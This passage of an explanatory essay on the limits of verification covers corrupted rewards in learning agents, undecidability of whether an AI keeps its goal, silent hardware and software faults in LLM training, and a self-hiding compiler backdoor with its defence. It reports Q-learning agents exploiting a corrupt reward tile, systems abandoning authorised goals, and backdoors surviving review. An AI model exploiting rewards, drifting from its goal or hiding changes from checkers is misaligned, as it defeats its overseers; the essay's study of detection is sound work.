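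Agents that learn by watching what people do are a borderline case. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which an agent and a person jointly influence which of two states they are in. Whenever the agent lets the person choose in state 2, it sees the person take action B, and the two of them then move to state 1 half the time. One explanation is that the person prefers state 2 and takes B because action A would always lead to state 1. A second is that the person prefers state 1 and takes A, which succeeds only half the time, but a perceptual fault in state 2 makes A look like B. Both explanations predict the same observations, and nothing the agent can see from state 1 helps it choose between them. If the agent considers faults less likely than sound perception, it concludes that the person prefers state 2 and stays there, which is the worst thing it could do if the second explanation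 is true.

### Limiting the damage

An agent without a second observer can still reduce the harm by pursuing the highest observed reward less single-mindedly. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simulated grid of tiles. A few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

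Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The softmax agent makes the same estimates but chooses more randomly. The quantilising agent explores the grid, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays in the state it picked.

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
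| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning and quantilising agents received about the same observed reward, but the Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned almost no true reward. The quantilising agents usually ended up on a goal tile. Their true reward varied a great deal between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, as one would expect if the random choice sometimes landed on the corrupt tile. The threshold made little difference, probably because all three settings exclude the empty tiles and include both the goal tiles and the corrupt one.

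The quantilising agent benefits from good tiles outnumbering corrupt ones, and it would do badly if they did not. It does not find out which tile is corrupt. Under the same easy conditions as before, Everitt and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps average regret to about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that always choose the best-looking state.

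### Corruption that stands out

An agent can sometimes identify corrupt states from ordinary feedback alone. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually between states, while corrupt rewards stand out. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of any two states can differ by no more than that distance. If two observed rewards differ by more, at least one of them must be false. Corrupt states must also violate this limit more than sound states do.

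The detection algorithm ranks the states by how badly they violate the rule. It then goes down the list, marking each state as corrupt, until it reaches one that has no violations with any unmarked state. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this finds all the corrupt states and no others if the assumptions hold.

Mancuso and colleagues tried the method in two gridworlds of 25 cells, in which the true reward was 10 at the goal and fell gradually to 6 at the far edges. In a few cells the agent saw a reward of 11 when the true reward was 6. One of these cells was next to cells with rewards of 7 and 6, and the differences of 4 and 5 exposed the error because neighbouring cells are only a distance of 1 apart. An agent that trusted the corrupted rewards collected a true reward of 48 on average. An agent with the detector collected 64, as much as one that could see the true rewards. It needed about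 twice as much training, although the researchers warn that such comparisons are noisy. The method also worked in a gridworld where the best route ran through corrupt cells, a case their guarantee of optimal behaviour does not cover.

The outside information in this case is the distance. Somebody has to know how quickly the true reward can change before the agent can recognise a change as too abrupt. The detector misses gradual corruption. Suppose the same grid has no false 11s, but a fault replaces each reward *r* with 16 − *r*. The goal now shows 6, the far edges show 10, and the cells worth 8 still show 8. The differences between cells are as large as before, so the detector marks nothing, but the agent will now head for the worst cells on the grid.

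### Whether a goal will last forever

Even a checker that has all the information, including the system's complete program, cannot predict in every case whether the system will ever abandon its goal. This result relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

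Li and colleagues use the halting problem to prove a result about goals. For any program, one can build a system that runs it internally, one instruction at a time. The system pursues its authorised goal while the program runs, and switches permanently to another goal if the program stops. It therefore keeps its authorised goal forever if and only if the program never stops. A checker that could decide, for every system of this kind, whether it will keep its goal would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists. Combining several checking programs doesn't help, because a single program can do the work of all of them.

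The theorem applies only to an unlimited future, systems with unlimited memory, and a checker that must always reach a correct verdict about every system in a class that includes these constructions. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular system will keep its goal, which is easy when the system has no instruction for changing it. A checker can also simulate a system for any fixed number of steps to see whether its goal changes, or decline to answer when it cannot tell.

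Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes this kind of obstacle as "computational, not informational" and examines which rules it affects. He considers a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI assistant's programs may run. If the rule is that a program must never open a safe, observation can confirm every violation, because a program that breaks the rule will eventually be seen opening the safe. But no method can confirm every case of compliance. His example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, so at present nobody can certify that the program is safe. If the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, neither violations nor compliance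 can always be confirmed, because a program that has not answered yet may still do so, and one that has answered every request so far may fail on the next.

Programs like these are unusual. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and some he had designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". A time limit makes every rule checkable in principle, but for some programs an always-correct checker needs almost as long as the limit. In practice, it is easier for a gatekeeper to admit only programs it can show to be safe, even though this turns away some harmless ones.

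Some related papers from 2026 have broader titles than their theorems support. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an AI agent that has a computer run one program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the dangerous program will run means solving the halting problem for the first program. This shows that no checker can work for every agent with unrestricted tools, but a checker might verify a particular agent, or all agents with a restricted set of tools. They also show that the problem becomes solvable when memory and running time are limited, though it is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect the worst cases to be impractical to solve. This result is more relevant to real computers. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to check one by one.

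*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to conclude that every non-trivial property of an interactive agent's behaviour is undecidable. The theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The paper's conclusion can hold only for a class of agents that includes arbitrary programs. If every agent must stop after a fixed number of steps, a checker can simulate each one to the end.

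Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the stronger claim that even if a self-modifying system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next modification. The proof shows only that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the verdict "safe" or "unsafe" stays the same across the modification. That may be undecidable simply because no algorithm can decide whether the system was safe in the first place, so the proof does not establish the claim for systems already known to be safe.

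The paper's own example has this flaw. A program counts as safe if it answers every input, but the modification turns it into a program that answers at most one, so the modified program is never safe. An algorithm that always prints "no" therefore correctly answers whether a program known to be safe now will be safe after the next step. The claim may be true of other kinds of self-modification, but it would need a different proof.

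Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the modifications a system can make. For example, a heating controller might retune its own feedback strength indefinitely but have no instruction that writes to its setpoint. Anyone who reads its program can see that it will never overwrite the setpoint, as long as the hardware executes the program correctly.

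## Faults in the hardware and software that do the checking

A heating controller with no instruction for changing its setpoint can still lose the setpoint if a memory cell fails or the processor calculates wrongly. Computers have checks for such faults, but the checks run on hardware and software that can also go wrong.

### Checksums

Suppose the controller stores settings for four rooms, 20, 18, 21 and 16 degrees, together with their sum, 75. It adds the settings up again before using them. If a memory fault has turned the 20 into 25, the new sum is 80. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether it was a setting or the stored sum.

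A plain sum misses some changes. If the first two settings trade places, the total is still 75. Multiplying each number by its position before adding catches the swap, because the total changes from 183 (20 + 36 + 63 + 64) to 185. Practical checksums mix the data much more thoroughly. A good 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly scrambled file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching.

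Checksums find a lot of real damage. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a study of 1.53 million disk drives by the storage company NetApp recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches in 41 months.

But a checksum can't detect an error that was already in the data when the system computed the checksum. If the resident chose 20 and a faulty keypad registered 25, the controller stores 25, 18, 21 and 16 with the sum 80, and the check passes every time. A better checksum would pass too, because a checksum only shows that the data have not changed since the system computed it. Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer make a similar point about encryption in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025): "Encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors."

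Memory chips have a similar protection called error-correcting codes, which store extra bits alongside the data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that the most common codes can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but are ineffective against three or more. These codes also can't detect errors that occur during a calculation. If a processor multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with the correct extra bits for 5.

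### Processors that calculate wrongly

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware or software produces a wrong result without signaling an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which files went missing from a database. The software that decompressed the files first calculated each file's size and skipped any file of size zero. One machine sometimes got zero for files that were not empty, so the software never wrote them to the database. The machine's logs and health monitoring showed nothing wrong.

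Engineers turned on detailed logging across all the machines involved and traced the fault to one of them, then to core 59, a single calculating unit in its processor. When this core computed 1.1⁵³ and dropped the decimals, it always got 0 instead of 156, although it correctly got 142 for 1.1⁵². The core could not have found the error by repeating the calculation, because it would have got 0 again.

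Facebook responded by running calculations with known answers on hundreds of thousands of machines, which exposed hundreds of defective processors. It could run these tests during maintenance, on a schedule, or in short bursts alongside ordinary work. The tests can miss defects because the errors depend on the data. For example, core 59 would have passed a test that computed only 1.1⁵².

Google found the same problem in a different way. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild and colleagues, calls such cores "mercurial". *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), on DSHR's Blog, quotes the paper's account of a data-analysis system that began to give wrong answers after a change to a software library. The change was correct, but it made the servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few servers repeatedly got those instructions wrong. Google found a few mercurial cores per several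 thousand machines.

In one of Google's examples, a core made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard method of encryption. When the core decrypted a message it had encrypted itself, the mistake cancelled out and the original message came back, but any other core that decrypted the message got gibberish. The faulty core would therefore always have passed an obvious test of encryption, which is to encrypt something, decrypt it and compare the result with the original.

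A second core can catch errors that the first one repeats. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rechecks selected operations on other cores. The system caught 87% of deliberately injected corruptions with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four, and it slowed the applications by 2 to 6%.

### Corruption while training a language model

Training a language model gives silent errors many chances to spread. At each step, the computers measure how wrong the model's predictions are (the loss). They then calculate a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. In large training runs, many chips combine their gradients, so an error on one chip can affect the whole model. Altenbernd and colleagues cite reports that silent errors disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every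 one to two weeks, and that Meta had six such incidents in a 54-day training run.

The loss, which engineers routinely watch for signs of trouble, can look normal while the parameters are going wrong. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withheld from use because of silent errors. They ran the same training on each faulty server and on a sound one. Any two sound servers produced exactly the same results, so every difference came from a fault. When they trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on the faulty and sound servers, but the parameters drifted steadily apart. One faulty server matched the sound one for 450 steps before it began to drift.

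Different parameters do not necessarily make a worse model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on particular tasks. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the sound server's model. Their answers differed from that model's no more than the answers of a model trained on the same examples in a different order. But on one faulty server the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and the final model scored 0%, compared with 90.79% for the sound server's model. Similar jumps in the middle of training on two other servers did no lasting harm.

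A fault that barely changes the training loss can do more damage than one that changes it sharply. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of small language models during training. Errors in some parts caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", which determine how much each word influences the model's processing of another, hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end. The next operation in the model squeezes these numbers into a narrow range, which hides the error from anyone monitoring the loss or the size of later values.

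Altenbernd and colleagues also injected errors, and found that errors in calculating gradients caused most of the damage, while errors in calculating predictions had little lasting effect. The two studies used different models and corrupted different amounts of data, which may explain the disagreement. Altenbernd and colleagues also flipped single bits, at rates they describe as a stress test. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a detailed simulation of faults in a graphics chip, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, so it is uncertain how closely the injected errors resemble real ones.

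One proposed defence extends the checksum from storage to calculation. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, then adding up each column of *C* must give the same result as adding up each column of *A* and multiplying those sums by *B*. A chip can compare the two results with little extra computation. Ma and colleagues tried this on their faulty servers, but it did not reliably detect the errors. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices. The method is also hard to extend to operations that lack such a rule.

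Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the work may be the best way to detect errors. They propose a spare copy of the model that picks one chip's share of the data at each training step, repeats the calculation and compares the gradients. Xia and colleagues repeat only the queries and keys, on the same chip. This works if, as they assume, faults are brief and don't affect both calculations in the same way, but it would miss a defect like core 59's. For the rest of the prediction step, they compare each chip with the median of the others, so that a faulty chip can't shift the standard it has to meet.

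### Three bugs at Anthropic

Software faults can also make a model worse without raising an alarm. In August and early September 2025, three bugs affected Claude, Anthropic's language model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains the bugs and why the company's own tests missed them.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent some requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people had much worse results than others.

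Another bug came from a wrong setting on 25 August. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

The third bug also affected the choice of tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, so it added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chips. With the workaround gone, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

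Anthropic checked for this kind of problem by running benchmarks and safety evaluations, having its engineers make spot checks, and releasing changes to a small group first. It says the evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests.

Noise can hide a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and a bug makes it fail on 0.8% of all questions. Its expected score falls by 0.64 percentage points, but on a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If the bug affected 16% of questions, the score would fall by 12.8 points. That drop would be obvious, but only if the test questions went through the faulty part of the system. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve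 its users.

Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic initially could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and grew. The cause was still hard to find because the bugs produced different symptoms on different systems and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. After the company reversed the token-selection change for one model, further complaints led it to do the same for Claude Opus 3.

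Looking for the compiler fault could also change it. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Ma and colleagues had a similar problem with their faulty servers. One server hardly ever made an error when they compared results after every part of the calculation, but it made errors at every training step when they compared only once per step. They think the frequent comparisons left the chips less busy, so the fault appeared less often.

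### Programs that test themselves

Benchmarks need known answers, which are not always available. In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993), Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test some programs by comparing each program's answers with one another.

Suppose a program *P* is meant to double any whole number from 0 to 999 and keep only the last three digits of the result. If *f* is the correct doubling function, then *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*), where each sum also keeps only its last three digits. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs *P* on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks whether the first two answers add up to the third.

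If the program usually passes, it must be close to a function of the form *cx*, where *c* is a constant. For example, if it fails 1% of random tests, some function of this form agrees with it on at least 98% of inputs. But the test can't determine *c*. A program that triples its input also passes every time, because 3*x* + 3*y* = 3(*x* + *y*).

To distinguish doubling from tripling, the tester needs at least one known value, such as *f*(1) = 2. Running the program *P* only on 1 is risky, because it might be wrong there and right almost everywhere else, or the reverse. Instead, the tester can pick random values of *x* and check that *P*(*x* + 1) − *P*(*x*) = 2.

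| What the program computes | *P*(20) + *P*(30) | *P*(50) | *P*(21) − *P*(20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2*x* | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 3*x* | 150 | 150 | 3 |
| 2*x* + 1 | 102 | 101 | 2 |
| *x*² | 300 | 500 | 41 |

Only 2*x* passes both tests. The tripling program passes only the addition test, and 2*x* + 1 passes only the difference test. The addition rule establishes the form of the function, but someone who knows what the program is for has to supply the known value that fixes the constant.

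The same property can correct occasional errors. Suppose the program doubles every number correctly except 53, for which it returns 0, much like core 59. A random test involves 53 about three times in 1,000, so 1,000 tests have about a 95% chance of finding the fault. A user who hasn't found it can still double 53 by calculating *P*(53 + *r*) − *P*(*r*) for a random *r*. If *r* is 10, this gives 126 − 20 = 106, which is correct, and the program never runs on 53. Repeating this with several values of *r* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

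These guarantees assume that the program's answer to one question does not depend on earlier questions. They also assume that the tester correctly picks the random numbers, adds the results and compares them. This is easier to ensure if the tester is much simpler than the program, but a faulty processor core could still add two wrong answers and report a match.

### Computers that test one another

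When any unit in a system might be faulty, the units can test each other. Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out when these tests are enough to identify the faulty units. Their model assumes that a test run by a sound unit always gives the correct result, while a test run by a faulty unit may give any result.

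Under these rules, a unit's report that it is sound is useless, because a faulty unit might report the same thing. A unit that reports itself faulty must be faulty, because a sound unit would never do so, but nothing guarantees that a faulty unit will report its fault.

Two units that test each other can't always identify which one is faulty. If each fails the other, at least one is faulty, but the results don't show which. The same problem arises with any even split. Suppose there are 2*t* units, of which up to *t* may be faulty. Divide them into two groups of *t*, and suppose that every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. The results would be the same whichever group was faulty, so identifying up to *t* faulty units requires at least 2*t* + 1 units.

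Identifying one faulty unit takes at least three units, and three are enough. If A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, there are eight possible patterns of results.

| A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A | Conclusion if at most one unit is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Sound | Sound | All sound |
| Sound | Sound | Faulty | A is faulty |
| Faulty | Sound | Faulty | A is faulty |
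| Faulty | Sound | Sound | B is faulty |
| Faulty | Faulty | Sound | B is faulty |
| Sound | Faulty | Sound | C is faulty |
| Sound | Faulty | Faulty | C is faulty |
| Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Impossible |

For example, if A is the faulty unit, B correctly passes C, C correctly fails A, and A may either pass or fail B. This gives the second or third row, depending on A's result. No other single fault produces either row. The last row requires at least two faulty units.

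The 2*t* + 1 requirement resembles the more than 2*q* observers that Everitt and colleagues require for a corrupt reward, but here no unit is judged by majority vote. Each unit in the ring has only one tester, and the diagnosis comes from combining the three verdicts. Diagnosing more faults requires at least *t* testers for each unit and a suitable arrangement of tests.

If more units are faulty than the assumed limit, the diagnosis can be badly wrong. Suppose A and B are both faulty. A may pass B, and B may fail C, while C correctly fails A. These results match the seventh row of the table, which lists C, the only sound unit, as faulty. If all three are faulty, they may pass one another and appear sound. A design flaw shared by all three could cause this.

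The model also assumes that a fault-free unit's test finds every fault and that whoever reads the results interprets them correctly. The first assumption would fail if the other cores tested Core 59 only with numbers that didn't expose its fault.

### A compiler that hides its own fault

People can check a program by reading the source code that programmers write, but a computer runs the executable, which a compiler produces from the source code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading the source code may therefore not be enough.

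Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use an existing version of the compiler to produce the next one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden changes. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret way to log in. When it translates a compiler's source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler. After producing an executable that contains the changes, the attacker can restore the original source code, and the changes will survive each time someone compiles it with the altered compiler.

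Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong. Recompiling doesn't help, because the altered compiler turns its clean source code into another altered compiler. Comparing the old and new executables may show no difference. Someone could find the hidden changes by examining the executable's instructions, but the tools for doing that are also compiled programs.

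David A. Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling as a way to detect such an attack, and developed it fully in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). It requires a second compiler (T), preferably one with a different origin from the suspect compiler (A).

First, T compiles A's source code to produce a new compiler, B. B's instructions differ from A's because T translates code differently, but B should do what the source code specifies. Then B compiles the same source code to produce C. If A contains no hidden change, A and B are two translations of the same program, so they should compile that source code into identical executables. Since A was itself produced by compiling the source code with A, C should match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden change that T does not share, C will lack that change and differ from A.

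T must translate A's source code correctly and must not contain a hidden change that would reproduce the one in A. It can contain other errors, and even other hidden changes. An attacker who had altered both compilers in the same way could still escape detection. Using a compiler from an unrelated source makes such an attack much harder but not impossible.

The method also depends on having the exact source code and settings that produced A, and on a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. If the compiler inserts the current time into each executable, for example, C may differ from A even when nothing is wrong. The computer that runs the procedure and the program that compares the files must also be sound. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions like these. He also demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one containing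 a deliberate attack, which the method detected.

A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but the source code may still be unsafe. If an attacker leaves a hidden login in the source code, T and B will both translate it faithfully and the files will match. Someone has to read the source code to find the login, and this is now worth doing because the source code describes the program that runs.

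## Whether a reasoner can establish its own reliability

The person who reads the source code can also misjudge it, and people usually check a judgement by thinking again with the same mind. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have asked whether people can show that their own senses, memory or reasoning are reliable without relying on them. Logicians have proved related results about formal systems of mathematics.

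### Checking a source of belief against itself

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to keep a record. You look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside, and I check whether there is one. If 97% of a large sample of such beliefs are true, perception seems reliable. But I have to look out of the window too, so my check relies on perception. A camera does not avoid the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph. Pointing out that people use their senses to make successful predictions does not help either, because they also use their senses to find out whether a prediction came true.

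Epistemic circularity is relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. It differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The claim that perception is reliable appears nowhere in the record of goldfinches and trees, but the compiler accepts each entry only because they trust their eyes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* extends the point to intuitive reason, introspection, memory and reasoning.

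Alston argues that a circular argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing what looks like a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that one is there, as long as there is no reason for doubt. Then my belief about the goldfinch can be justified before I have any justification for believing that perception is reliable, and I can use beliefs like it to support the conclusion that perception is reliable.

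Some philosophers reject that supposition and require a justified belief that perception is reliable. Alston replies that this requirement never ends. If an experience is not enough without a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, then the experience and that belief together should not be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable. He asks why, if we can stop somewhere, we can't stop at the experience itself.

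Alston argues only that circularity does not prevent the argument from working, not that it does work. He also concedes that it cannot persuade people who really distrust their senses, because they would not accept the premises. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that such arguments have further limits, which make the drawbacks of Alston's view more serious than he thought.

One problem is that a fortune-teller could compile a similar record by asking a crystal ball whether its earlier predictions came true. On Alston's view, the two arguments differ if perception really justifies beliefs and crystal balls don't, but the fortune-teller might be as satisfied with the result as I am.

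### A hundred readings of a fuel gauge

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* summarises a sharper version of this problem, which the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne finds out how much fuel is in her car by reading the gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to believe that it is reliable or that it isn't. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From that belief and the reading, she concludes that the gauge was right.

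Suppose Roxanne checks a gauge a hundred times, each time comparing the reading with a belief she took from that same reading. She records a hundred agreements and infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is a bad test because a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

We can make this precise with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the gauge is good divided by its probability if the gauge is bad. Suppose a good gauge matches, 95% of the time, a measuring stick dipped into the tank, while the needle of a bad gauge stops at random at one of four marks.

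| Result | Probability if the gauge is good | Probability if the gauge is bad | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reading agrees with a belief based on it | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| The reading agrees with the measuring stick | 95% | 25% | 3.8 |

If Roxanne initially thinks her gauge is equally likely to be good or bad, three agreements with the stick multiply the odds in favour of a good gauge by 3.8³, or about 55, so her confidence should rise from 50% to about 98%. A hundred agreements with her own beliefs leave the odds unchanged, so her confidence should stay at 50%.

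The readings themselves can still give Roxanne good reason to suspect a fault, for example if the needle jumped from a quarter to full while the car was parked overnight. But she would be relying on her knowledge that petrol does not appear in tanks by itself, which she did not learn from the gauge.

### What bootstrapping means for reliabilism

Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne reads the dial with good eyesight, so her belief about the reading is justified. The gauge is reliable, so her belief about the tank is justified too. Together, these beliefs entail that the gauge was right on that occasion. After a hundred such occasions, she can conclude by ordinary induction that the gauge is reliable. Every step seems to meet the reliabilist standard, so reliabilism seems to imply that she is justified in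 a conclusion she clearly hasn't tested.

The disagreement is partly about what Roxanne's evidence is. If she is entitled to write "the tank was full and the gauge read full", her record is evidence that the gauge is reliable, because a random needle would match the tank only a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 only if she is limited to writing "the gauge read full and I believed it". Reliabilists have trouble limiting her to this weaker entry, because they hold that her belief about the tank is justified.

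Reliabilists could say that bootstrapping as a whole is unreliable. If Roxanne used it on a hundred gauges, fifty of them broken, she would approve all hundred. This seems right, but reliabilists then have to explain how a series of steps can be unacceptable when each step is acceptable. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on bootstrapping are enough to block Vogel's argument, and that rejecting bootstrapping altogether would be a mistake. Another option is to require people to test a method against their other methods, as Roxanne could do with the measuring stick.

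Some philosophers instead accept that a bootstrapped belief can be knowledge. Kallestrup (2012) argues in *Bootstrap and rollback* that recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge fail because the arguments suffer from a more general form of epistemic circularity.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. In one of his examples, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red. The boy asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white under red lights. This is too easy a way to rule out the red lights. But if the father must first know that his eyes are reliable, it is hard to see how he could ever begin to find that out. *Easy knowledge* replies that people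 can have such basic knowledge without the absurd results, and questions whether Cohen's bootstrapping case is even possible.

Titelbaum calls an investigation "no-lose" if it might justify a claim but could not undermine it, and suggests that no theory of knowledge should allow such investigations. He argues that avoiding both no-lose investigations and scepticism means giving up one of two attractive ideas. One is that people are justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from their justified beliefs. The other is that justification can depend on facts a person has no access to, such as whether a gauge works.

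Roxanne's investigation is no-lose because she counts a single look at the dial twice. A record of perceptual beliefs doesn't have to be no-lose, because looking again, or touching what I saw, can give a conflicting result. For example, a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. Perception can therefore provide evidence of its own mistakes. Agreement is weaker evidence that perception is reliable, because the senses would still agree if they all shared the same error. Similarly, metrologists could not detect the wear common to BIPM's working standards by comparing them with one another.

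### Where the demand for reasons ends

Alston argues that even if a circular argument can justify a belief, nobody can show that all of its premises are justified. Suppose I cite my track record to show that I am justified in trusting perception. To show that I am justified in accepting an entry in that record, I need a principle on which visual experience justifies belief. But Alston assumes that experience can justify belief only if it is reliable, so to defend the principle I have to show that I am justified in believing that perception is reliable. This is what I set out to show, so my argument is now logically circular and proves nothing.

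Starting with a different source only delays the problem, because there are few sources of belief and we soon have to rely on one we have already used. Alston concludes that we cannot state and defend every part of the support for any belief. He does not think this leads to scepticism, because a person can be justified in believing something without having shown that they are, and we can defend any particular belief as long as we leave others unexamined for the moment.

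On this view, we have to trust some source before we can check anything, but a source doesn't deserve trust just because someone already relies on it. Roxanne can check her fuel gauge by dipping a stick in the tank, but any check of perception as a whole has to use perception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, also argues in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) that supporting itself can't be what makes a rule of reasoning good. Induction predicts that past patterns will continue. We can defend it by pointing out that it has worked so far, but that defense is itself inductive. Yudkowsky imagines creatures with the opposite rule, who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. Their rule supports itself just as well as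 ours does.

Yudkowsky answers that we should keep examining our methods, including induction and our own brains, using the best methods we have now, because we have nothing else to use. He warns that this circularity is not an excuse to stop asking questions. The creatures could follow the same advice and never give up their rule, since each new failure would only make them more confident in it. So the advice helps people whose methods are already good enough to reveal some of their faults, but nobody can confirm that they are one of these people without relying on those same methods.

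### Why people cannot consistently believe they are usually wrong

Evidence can also count against one's reliability. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which does not track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. An anti-reliable instrument can be very useful. If Roxanne learned that her gauge read "full" when the tank was empty and "empty" when it was full, she could reverse every reading.

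She can't treat her own beliefs this way. If she believes that the tank is full and also that her belief is false, she has to conclude that the tank isn't full. Once she does, she no longer holds the belief she was correcting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the general form of the argument, which goes back to Roy Sorensen. A person is an anti-expert about a statement if she believes it and it is false, or if she doesn't believe it and it is true. Someone who knows exactly what she believes can't believe that she is an anti-expert without being inconsistent. If she believes the statement, she could be an anti-expert only if it were false, which contradicts her belief. If she doesn't believe it, she could be an anti-expert only if it were true, so believing that she is one would commit her to the statement.

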